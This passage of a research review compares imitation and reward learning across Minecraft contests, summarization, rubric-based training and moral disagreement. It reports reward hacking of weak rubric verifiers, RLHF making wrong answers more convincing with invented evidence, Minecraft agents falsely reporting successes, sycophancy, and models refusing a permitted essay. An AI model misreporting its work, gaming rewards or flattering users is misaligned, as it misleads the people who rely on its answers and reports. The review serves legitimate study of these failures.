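To score the entries, the organizers ran two agents in the same Minecraft world and showed both videos to a human judge, who picked the better one or called a draw. A rating system called TrueSkill, which works somewhat like chess ratings, turned these verdicts into an estimate of each agent's skill. The organizers then put the four tasks on a common scale:

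$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)},$$

where $x$ is an agent's rating on a task, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the ratings on that task. The minimum of 1 prevents tiny differences from looking large when all the agents perform alike. These scores are relative to the other agents in the same contest, so they can't be compared between years or converted into success rates.

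### Hand-written scripts beat learned preferences

In 2022, teams could start from VPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to imitate people playing Minecraft in online videos. The organizers' baseline was VPT trained further to imitate the task recordings. The table shows some of the scores from *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023).

| Entry | Method | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
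|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoUp (1st) | Scripts, trained detectors, imitation | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | Copying the most similar recorded moment | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (3rd) | Imitation with extra weight on rare actions | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Baseline | Imitation | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation and learned preferences | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
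| KABasalt | Imitation and learned preferences | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random agent | None | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |
| Expert human 1 | | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| Expert human 2 | | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |

GoUp noticed that in all four tasks the agent walks around, finds a target and then does a job there. The team labelled thousands of images by hand to train detectors for caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. An imitation model controlled the agent's walking, and scripts handled much of the rest. To build a house, for example, the agent ran fixed sequences of actions for pillars, walls and doors. Much of the task was specifiable in Karpathy's sense, because GoUp could write down a way to build a house even though it could not write down what makes one good.

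Imitation alone had trouble with rare but essential actions. The 2021 baseline learned to walk up to waterfalls but seldom made one, probably because pouring out the water is a tiny fraction of what players do in the recordings, as Shah and colleagues point out. Behavioural cloning gives such moments little weight, as it does with rare hazards on the road. Voggite gave rare actions more weight and hand-coded some of the changes in behaviour that should follow them. It scored 0.43 on the waterfall task, compared with −0.23 for the baseline.

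The two entries that used learned preferences scored about the same as the baseline. KAIROS collected human comparisons of its agent's videos during training, and combined reward learning with imitation of the recordings. KABasalt planned something similar, but its main achievement was getting VPT to work with existing reward-learning software, so its score is weak evidence about the method. Both teams won research prizes, as did UniTeam. The organizers allowed any method, but they ran the contest to encourage learning from human feedback, so they asked their advisers to reward interesting research separately. The advisers generally preferred elegant and ambitious approaches, even those with low scores.

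KAIROS had won the 2021 contest with hand-written rules that switched between scripted behaviours and a navigation policy trained by imitation. When it moved to learned preferences a year later, it came ninth. The competitors had changed too, so this isn't a controlled comparison of the two methods.

*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes another attempt at reward learning, by the team NotYourRL. The team ran out of time to collect human judgments, so it generated preferences by rule, always ranking human clips above the agent's, the agent's above random ones, and later clips above earlier ones. Its reward model predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but training on this reward did not visibly improve the agent. The team instead submitted an agent trained only by imitation,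 which came third. A model can predict rule-based preferences like these by recognizing human play, without learning what makes a waterfall good. As in the robot tasks, accuracy on new pairs did not show that the reward was useful for training.

### What the undecided judgments measure

Judges in 2021 called 80% of comparisons a draw. In 2022 they did so for 28% of comparisons on caves, 31% on waterfalls and 44% on both pens and houses. These rates depend heavily on how similar the agents were, not only on how hard the outcomes were to judge. If two agents wander through a village and build nothing, a draw is the right verdict, and every judge might agree on it. Pens tied with houses for the highest share of draws in 2022, although their written description is the most exact of the four and specifies the gate and the number of animals.

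The drop from 80% is also hard to interpret, because the organizers replaced a small pool of contractors with a larger group of screened online workers, who had to justify each choice. Agents also improved between the two contests. Judges rated both human experts above every agent on every task, so they could evidently recognize good work. To measure judge agreement properly, the organizers would need several people to judge the same pair of videos.

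### The road to a diamond

Diamonds were hard to obtain even with a precise reward. No team got one in 2019, according to *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020), although the best team came within an item or two.

The 2021 contest had two tracks. The research track banned hand-written behaviour and limited training to eight million steps, or about 450 full episodes. Its winner averaged 77 points, less than the total reward for every item up to a stone pickaxe, and no agent obtained a diamond. The other track lifted both restrictions. The team WinOrGoHome designed 20 useful actions, added its own intermediate rewards, and trained on 625 million frames. Its agent obtained a diamond in 21 of 100 episodes and averaged 646 points. The same team's imitation agent averaged 23 points in the research track.

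The team that placed second in the open track scripted everything except chopping down trees, which its agent learned by imitation, and got diamonds in 10% of runs. Kanervisto and colleagues explain that crafting an item takes one if-then statement to script but is hard to learn, because an agent has to craft a wooden pickaxe only once per episode and learning algorithms rarely encounter the step. Finding and reaching a tree is hard to program but learnable. Scripts therefore had an advantage whether the goal was clear or vague, so GoUp's victory in BASALT is poor evidence that vague goals in particular cause learning to fail.

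Much more training later reduced the need for scripts. One version of VPT obtains diamonds in 20% of runs. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it learned from about 2,000 hours of recordings by paid players and then from about 230,000 hours of reinforcement learning. DreamerV3, which Google DeepMind researchers helped develop, learned from rewards for the intermediate items, without human recordings and with a somewhat simplified set of actions. Scientific American reported that it needed about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond.

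Its successor, Dreamer 4, practised only inside a model trained to predict what happens next in recorded games (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). The reward was also learned, from event records that showed when players had obtained each item. The agent got a diamond in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%. Reinforcement learning on this reward beat imitation from the same starting point, by a larger margin for harder items. A learned reward can therefore help in Minecraft when it is trained on precise, plentiful labels, which neither BASALT team had.

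### Agents in 2026

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports the clearest success so far. Four copies of a general-purpose coding agent had the single goal of killing the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. They wrote 2,783 programs, died 605 times, and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. The server's log confirmed the win. The agents' progress reports were less reliable. One agent's program announced a success that had not happened, and another agent reported returning with valuable items one second after it had burned to death. The first agent corrected itself within two minutes, and a teammate caught the second error within three.

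This was a single run on Easy difficulty, and the software gave the agents information about blocks hidden behind solid rock. Such information can make a large difference. *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the same tools with and without it. Three mid-sized models obtained a diamond in 76% to 94% of runs with hidden information, but in only 32% to 40% when the tools were limited to what the agent had seen or touched. A stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached 72% under the stricter condition. The diamond count is equally precise in both conditions, but it doesn't show whether the agent searched for the diamond or the software located it.

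Neither study included a task that needs human judges. Ryu and colleagues tested their system, Mirror, on both clear and vague goals. A video model trained on recordings of people playing generates a short video of what a good player would do next. A second model learns by trial and error which keys and mouse movements produce that result. After five hours of practice in the game, with no reward, Mirror found caves and made waterfalls more often than any method without hand-written rules. A version trained on recorded actions, without practice in the game, obtained diamonds nearly eight times as often as Dreamer 4.

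Better imitation thus helped with both kinds of goal. But Ryu and colleagues scored the BASALT tasks by objective criteria instead of human comparisons, so a waterfall didn't have to be beautiful to count. Such checks roughly track human opinion. In *MineExplorer* (2026), people rated runs by Claude Opus 4.6 on a five-point scale. Runs that passed every automatic check averaged close to 4, and runs that failed every check averaged below 3.

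### How fair is the comparison?

The Diamond and BASALT contests differed in more than their goals. BASALT's shorter tasks should have given it an advantage, since experienced players finish them in one to seven minutes but need about 20 to get a diamond. But Diamond had a longer history and attracted more effort, with 1,190 submissions in 2021 compared with BASALT's 271. Difficulty also affects success when goals are clear. In *MineExplorer*, which uses automatic checks to define success on every task, most models' success rates fell by about half from the easiest tasks to the hardest.

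Skill at building probably mattered more than taste. Milani and colleagues found that the 2022 agents could all get around, and differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. The gap between the best agent and the lower-scoring human was smallest for waterfalls (0.73), followed by houses (1.17), caves (1.38) and pens (2.18). If vagueness had been the main obstacle, we would expect the smallest gaps on caves and pens, where the goals are clearer. These comparisons are rough, because each task's scale depends on how widely the entries differed on it.

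The preference-based entries also had very little human feedback to learn from. For the final retraining, a team had at most ten hours of feedback and four days on one older graphics card across all four tasks. The judges who ranked the final agents spent 273 hours on 3,049 comparisons, or more than five minutes each. At that rate, ten hours would yield about 112 comparisons, or 28 per task. Shorter clips and simpler questions would yield more, but Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human comparisons for each Atari game.

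The vague goals did make agents harder to develop. Without a reward, BASALT teams struggled to tell whether a change had helped. The 2021 public leaderboard had too few judgments to guide them, and its ranking was completely different from the final one. Diamond teams, by contrast, could run an agent overnight and check its score.

GoUp's waterfalls allow a comparison within a single task, with the same team, budget and agent. *BEDD* reports that judges also answered separate questions about each part of the result. GoUp's agent made a waterfall about as often as the human experts did, but it was much worse at choosing a good location and taking a good picture. Making the waterfall is the part that a program can most easily check, and also the part that GoUp could most easily script.

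## How do they do on open-ended answers graded by people or rubrics?

Summaries have no formal criterion but take only minutes to judge, which makes them convenient for comparing imitation with reward learning.

### Learning to summarize

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to imitate the short summaries that Reddit users had added to about 123,000 of their own posts. They then trained these models further by RLHF, using hired people's comparisons of pairs of summaries.

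Models trained to imitate the original posters' summaries roughly matched them in quality, as theory predicts, while models trained on a learned reward did better. Judges preferred an imitation model's summaries to the posters' own 43% of the time, and preferred those of a reward-trained model a tenth of the size 61% of the time. When judges rated summaries out of seven, an imitation model got full marks for 20% of its summaries and a reward-trained model of the same size for 45%, compared with 23% for the posters' own.

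The comparison somewhat favours reward learning. The human judgments took thousands of hours to collect, and Stiennon and colleagues had no equally labour-intensive set of high-quality demonstrations for training the imitation models. The reward-trained models also wrote longer summaries, which explains about a third of the larger model's lead over imitation.

Labellers made the same choice as the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. In an earlier project, labellers and researchers had understood quality differently, and the model learned to write summaries that labellers liked but researchers thought fairly poor. To get closer agreement this time, the researchers specified much of what they wanted through training. They gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and sent them regular feedback.

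They also tested how far they could optimize against a reward model by weakening the penalty on drift from the imitation policy. The summaries improved at first but then got worse, until higher reward scores went with summaries that people liked less. Optimizing ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary, stopped helping sooner and at a much lower quality. The learned reward was a better proxy than ROUGE, but both failed when optimized too far.

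### The shape of over-optimization

Measuring this decline precisely would take a huge number of human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models were trained on most of these labels. The researchers then optimized answers to score well on the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

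They measured the amount of optimization by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting point. They optimized either by best-of-$n$, keeping the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, or by reinforcement learning. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

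where $\alpha$ reflects how much optimization helps at first, $\beta$ reflects how quickly the reward model's errors cancel the benefit, and both differ between the two methods. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$ for best-of-$n$. Keeping the best of 43 answers then raises the gold score by 0.83, which is the maximum. Keeping the best of 1,000 raises it by only 0.66, and at about 180,000 the gain is gone. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula from results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

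Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. The larger of two policies gained less from optimization but did not over-optimize more, whereas the larger networks in the traffic simulations did. Penalizing drift had about the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

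The gold model's judgments are consistent, so disputed or inconsistent judgments can't explain the decline. Over-optimization requires only a reward model that has learned imperfectly from limited data. The decline also occurs under DPO.

Collecting more data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. Their theory predicts that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

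$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If data is the limit, squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million, raises the best achievable gain by only about 40%. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, this formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold score. With the smallest reward model, plain $\log M$ fitted about as well, but that is also slow growth.

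Aouad and colleagues then added noise to the labels to simulate judges who are unsure about close pairs. This changed a third of the labels, but the growth followed nearly the same pattern. Random disagreement between judges may therefore be less of a problem than mistakes that most judges share, because more data averages out only the random disagreement.

### Wrong answers that convince people

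Experiments with a gold model show whether training exploits a reward model, but not whether it exploits people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human judges on tasks where the researchers knew the right answers.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five judges had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct. The researchers trained the model with two rewards, one fitted to human judgments of such arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. The students usually wrote a few simple tests, so the training reward imitated this by checking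 only the two easiest tests for each problem.

| Task and training reward | Change in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers judged correct, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely improved. The last two columns cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare how convincing the errors were. After training, the model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for one answer. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test a judge wrote. The judges spent as much time as before or slightly more, so they had not become lazier. When the researchers trained the model on true correctness instead, its answers improved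 and its errors misled people far less often.

However, the training had serious flaws, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The software cut each passage to its first few hundred words. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the passage. The policy usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognize it, so training could do little except make the arguments more persuasive.

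When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passages and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. They retrained in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human judges. In the programming task, the software also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but nobody has measured how much this affected the result.

The trained models did mislead the judges more easily, but the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. It supports the narrower claim that training on a reward that can't reflect correctness can make wrong answers more convincing. In reading comprehension, developers can fix this by supplying the passage. The questions were well specified and each had a known right answer, so the failure came from how the answers were checked, not from vague questions.

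### Training on a rubric

A rubric breaks a judgment into smaller checks, which should make each one more reliable. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own criteria, such as listing at least three symptoms of a disease. An AI verifier marks each criterion $k$ as present ($g_k = 1$) or absent ($g_k = 0$), and the reward is

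$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

Criteria with negative weights describe faults to avoid. Suppose a rubric has two desirable items worth 5 and 3 and a fault worth −2. An answer that includes the first item, omits the second and avoids the fault scores $(5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7$. The rubrics used for training had only positive weights.

The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separately on medicine and science, once in each field with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers by the same rubrics but was not used in training. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong verifier agreed on 92% in both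 fields.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training verifier had newly credited since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\, N_t\, J_t}{\sum w\, N_t}.$$

The sums run over all questions and criteria. $N_t$ is 1 for a newly credited criterion and $J_t$ is 1 for one that the whole panel rejected.

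| Field | Verifier used in training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores levelled off. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise in exploitation on medical questions, so the first model's small size doesn't fully explain it.

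Part of the rise may be arithmetic, because the verifier's mistakes make up more of any new apparent gains once real improvements run out. But with the weak verifier, the answers did eventually get worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong verifier, it was 0.316 at step 450.

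Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. In 36% of cases, the verifier credited an answer that met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied, or a claim without the required explanation. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types barely changed between verifiers, between fields or during training. The experiment varied the quality of the verifier but not the kind of rubric, so it can't show whether the mix would also stay the same with vaguer goals.

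Another measurement helps separate vague tasks from difficult ones. The panel scored the untrained model's answers at 0.75 when its prompt included the medical criteria and 0.25 when it didn't. Training with the weak verifier never raised the lower score above 0.38. The model could already write most of what the rubric required, but it couldn't infer the criteria from the question alone. Someone could supply this missing information, just as one added sentence made a supposedly impossible software task solvable.

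To detect when training stops helping, the researchers had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. This gap tracked the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Under the weak verifier, the training reward gave no sign of when to stop. The method doesn't need an outside judge, but it measures progress towards the rubric, so it is unlikely to reveal what the rubric leaves out.

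### Good grading by an incomplete rubric

The strong verifier solved only part of the problem. In the medical run that used it, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when judging without it. The panel also rated each quality from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
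|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Criteria that rewarded answers for including something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. This is probably because it is far easier to list facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and longer answers contained more false claims. This fits the economists' account of teachers paid by test scores, since the rewarded quality, completeness, competed with brevity and accuracy.

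A weak verifier gives credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, whereas an incomplete rubric can reward a worse answer even when the verifier applies it correctly. A better verifier reduces the first problem. Switching from the weak verifier to the strong one cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, so the weak verifier accounted for more than half of the loss in each field. The rubric may explain much of the rest, but its share is unclear because the strong verifier still made some mistakes.

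The judges without a rubric still had instructions, which named five qualities, including conciseness, and told them to pay special attention to factual errors. Different instructions might have produced a smaller gap. On HealthBench questions, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24, so the size of the loss also depends on the questions. All the judges were AI models, and each combination of field and verifier had only one training run.

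### What reward models miss in creative writing

A rubric for medical answers can at least list facts, but two pieces of creative writing can both be free of errors and still differ greatly in quality. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, from poems to advertisements. The benchmark excludes texts with factual mistakes, serious grammatical errors or clear departures from the instructions. Trained annotators rated the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair was included only if at least two of three annotators agreed which text was better and the scores differed by at least one point.

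Four reward models of the kind RLHF normally uses picked the better text 52.7% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Fourteen general-purpose language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%. Reward models reach about 95% on the objective parts of RewardBench, an older benchmark that tests whether a model recognizes factual errors, unsafe content and failures to follow instructions.

This drop may not be entirely due to subjectivity, because two competent stories are also closer in quality than a correct answer and a wrong one. The Chinese pairs allow a rough check because their quality gap was wider, with median scores of 3 and 1, compared with 3 and 2 in English. The standard reward models did about equally badly in both languages, so a small difference in quality is unlikely to be the main explanation. The choice of models may matter more, since one of the four was built for mathematics.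 Two of them also have almost identical English results in every genre, possibly because of a copying error.

Generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they choose, sometimes did better. One reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, but two others scored only 50% to 63%, so writing out reasoning is not enough by itself. Disagreement among the three annotators also limits how accurate any model can be. Two of them will often agree by chance, so some pairs probably have no widely accepted winner.

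If a reward model barely beats chance at recognizing good writing, optimizing against it won't reliably produce better writing. Training may instead favour other traits the reward model has learned to reward, such as length, formatting and sycophancy. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues call these "survivor features" because they survive when a single number has to represent many preferences.

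### Better stories, but less variety

Readers can also lose variety, which a single comparison of answers doesn't measure. If a thousand people ask for a story about a lighthouse, each might get a good story that is nearly the same as everyone else's. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured variety in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every stage of training. The paper measured how much the meanings of 16 generated answers to each prompt differed. The table gives averages over 15 tasks, as percentages of the variety in the base model, which was trained only to predict text.

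| Version | Change from supervised fine-tuning | Change from DPO | Change from reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | | | −7 | 93% |

Imitation caused most of the loss of variety in the first two versions. The Think model had learned from the written reasoning of just two other AI models, while the Instruct model's examples came from more varied sources. The results don't show that imitation always reduces variety this much, and copying many different human writers might preserve more of it. The two models are also hard to compare because the Instruct model started from a copy of the Think model that had already lost most of its variety. Turning off the Think model's written reasoning did not bring the variety back.

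In story writing, the base model's 16 answers contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 for both fully trained versions. Yet an AI judge preferred the fully trained versions' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The models trained only by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their variety but won only about half of their comparisons, probably because their training didn't reward good stories.

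A judge who compares two stories can tell which is better, but not whether the model would write almost the same story for the next person. The usual preference data therefore doesn't measure variety, however careful the judges are. To reward variety, judges would have to look at several of the model's answers together.

Losing variety isn't always harmful. On school mathematics problems, the 16 answers contained the equivalent of only 1.3 distinct ones, but most users want one correct solution. Some of the lost variety was also errors. In one set of programming tasks, only 38% of the reduction remained when Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct programs. But the Think model also lost 78% of the base model's variety on conversations about contested values, where no single answer would satisfy everyone.

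## How do they do on moral questions, personal advice and value conflicts?

If a verifier gives medical answers credit for criteria they don't meet, the developer can switch to a better verifier, but that is not enough for many moral questions. Suppose 100 thoughtful people compare two replies to someone whose brother drives drunk. Sixty prefer the reply that recommends calling the police, and 40 prefer the one that recommends talking to the brother first. If everyone has read both replies carefully, neither group has made an error that a more capable verifier could correct. Someone still has to decide how the model should handle the disagreement, and standard training methods can settle this without anyone noticing that there was a choice.

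### What one reward does to a split vote

In RLHF, the Bradley–Terry model turns this vote into a difference in reward:

$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41.$$

At this point the reward still records the split, but optimization can erase it. With a penalty of weight $\beta$ on drift from the reference model, the odds of the two replies in the best policy are

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times 1.5^{1/\beta}.$$

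Suppose the model starts by giving each reply half the time. With $\beta = 1$, it ends up giving A 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives A 98% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.05$, it gives A almost always. DPO produces the same odds if it fits the same votes exactly.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a model trained with no penalty gives only the majority's answer. It proposes a different penalty that makes the model's answers match the raters' proportions. The ordinary penalty does this only by chance, because the result also depends on how often the model gave each answer to begin with. If the model had started by giving B 90% of the time, $\beta = 1$ would leave it giving A only 14% of the time.

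Matching the proportions also has a drawback, because two people with the same problem would get opposite advice by chance. A reply that explained both options might suit more people than either A or B, but raters can choose it only if someone includes it in the comparison.

### How often raters disagree

People who compare chatbot answers often disagree about which is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets of these comparisons: MultiPref, in which four people judged each pair of answers, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five did. Raters disagreed about which answer was better, and at least one had more than a slight preference, on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

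Few of these disputes were moral, so how often they occurred doesn't show how often people disagree about right and wrong. When the researchers sorted samples of them by cause, answer length was the most common, contributing to 38% of disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. About a fifth involved an ambiguous request. In MultiPref, 20% were about which of two refusals was better, and 5% were about whether to refuse at all.

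Reward models treat pairs of answers that divide people much like pairs on which people agree. Using a small difference in reward to identify the divisive pairs worked no better than guessing. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, where guessing scores 0.5. Developers usually replace the individual votes with the majority's choice, which makes a 60:40 split look unanimous. But training on every individual vote didn't help, so it is probably also hard to predict from the text which answers will divide people. Models that predicted a spread of ratings for each answer did somewhat better, with the best scoring 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2.

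On the MultiPref dataset, an AI judge picked a winner about as often when human raters disagreed about which answer was better (74% of pairs) as when they agreed (73%). When human raters disagreed about whether a model should refuse a request, the judge preferred compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18% of the time. A developer who relied on this judge would favor compliance in these disputed cases without having decided to.

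Other researchers treat disagreement as noise. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) analyse DPO and related methods when some labels are wrong. They prove that a model can predict preferences on new examples almost perfectly, even with many flipped labels, if it has enough data and the preferences are easy to distinguish. This robustness is useful when 40% of raters have misread the answers, but it is a problem when they hold a different considered view, because the model learns to ignore that view. Both situations produce a 60:40 vote, so a developer has to ask raters for their reasons to tell them apart.

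### Stress-testing a written specification

Developers can write down how a model should behave instead of relying on votes. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, is a detailed public document of principles, rules and examples. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models violate such a document more often where its guidance is unclear. It is one of the most direct measurements of how an unclear specification relates to failure.

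The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as diplomatic cooperation. They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and, for each pair, had AI models write a user request that brought the two into conflict. In one request, the user wants a thrilling story about 14-year-old shoplifters with no moral lesson, which sets responsible creativity against moral instruction. They also generated versions in which the user already leans towards one of the values. After they removed failed attempts, more than 410,000 requests remained.

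Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. For each value, an AI model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The disagreement among a set of models $M$ on request $x$ is

$$D(x, M) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \operatorname{SD}\big(\{r_i^v\}_{i \in M}\big),$$

where $r_i^v$ is model $i$'s score on value $v$ and SD is the standard deviation. If five models score 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5 on one value, $D$ is at least 1.67. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5.

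Three AI judges then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. An answer failed if most judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table gives results for 1,000 requests of each type.

| Requests | At least one model fails | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

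When the researchers grouped requests more finely by disagreement, the rate at which all five models failed rose from 0.7% in the lowest group to 9.7% in the highest.

The middle column rises partly because five very different answers are more likely to include a bad one. That can't explain the last column, because varied answers should also make it more likely that at least one passes. When all five fail, the document may leave no clearly acceptable answer. The researchers found cases like this, including one where helping the user broke a safety principle but refusing broke the instruction to assume the user's best intentions.

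The study does not show that unclear guidance caused the failures. Nobody rewrote the unclear passages to see whether failures fell, and sensitive topics might cause both disagreement and violations. Ambiguous verdicts were also counted as failures, so the failure rate partly reflects the vagueness of the guidance itself. The requests were designed to force conflicts, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

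The judges often disagreed about what the document required. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two judges, was 0.42. One response outlined a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. One judge accepted it because it contained nothing false, and another rejected it because of the omissions. By majority vote, all five models failed on 9.7% of the high-disagreement requests. If one judge's objection had been enough to fail an answer, that share would have been 49.4%.

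The models sometimes all responded the same way and still did not comply with the Model Spec. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec tells them to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. The Model Spec also did not distinguish good answers from mediocre ones. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every model refused and every refusal counted as compliant, but only some models suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves.

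Where the guidance was unclear, models from different companies tended to favour different values. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, while OpenAI models more often expressed efficiency. Training had filled the gaps in the written specifications with defaults that the developers may not have chosen.

### Approval as a proxy for good advice

Sycophancy is the characteristic failure of training on people's approval. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts that Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants in 2023. They also found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

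Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes this worse. Let $p$ be the probability that the model agrees with a user's false belief before reinforcement learning. Let $\Delta$ be the average reward for agreeing answers minus the average for answers that correct the user. With light optimization, the probability of agreement changes by approximately

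$$\frac{1}{\beta}\, p(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

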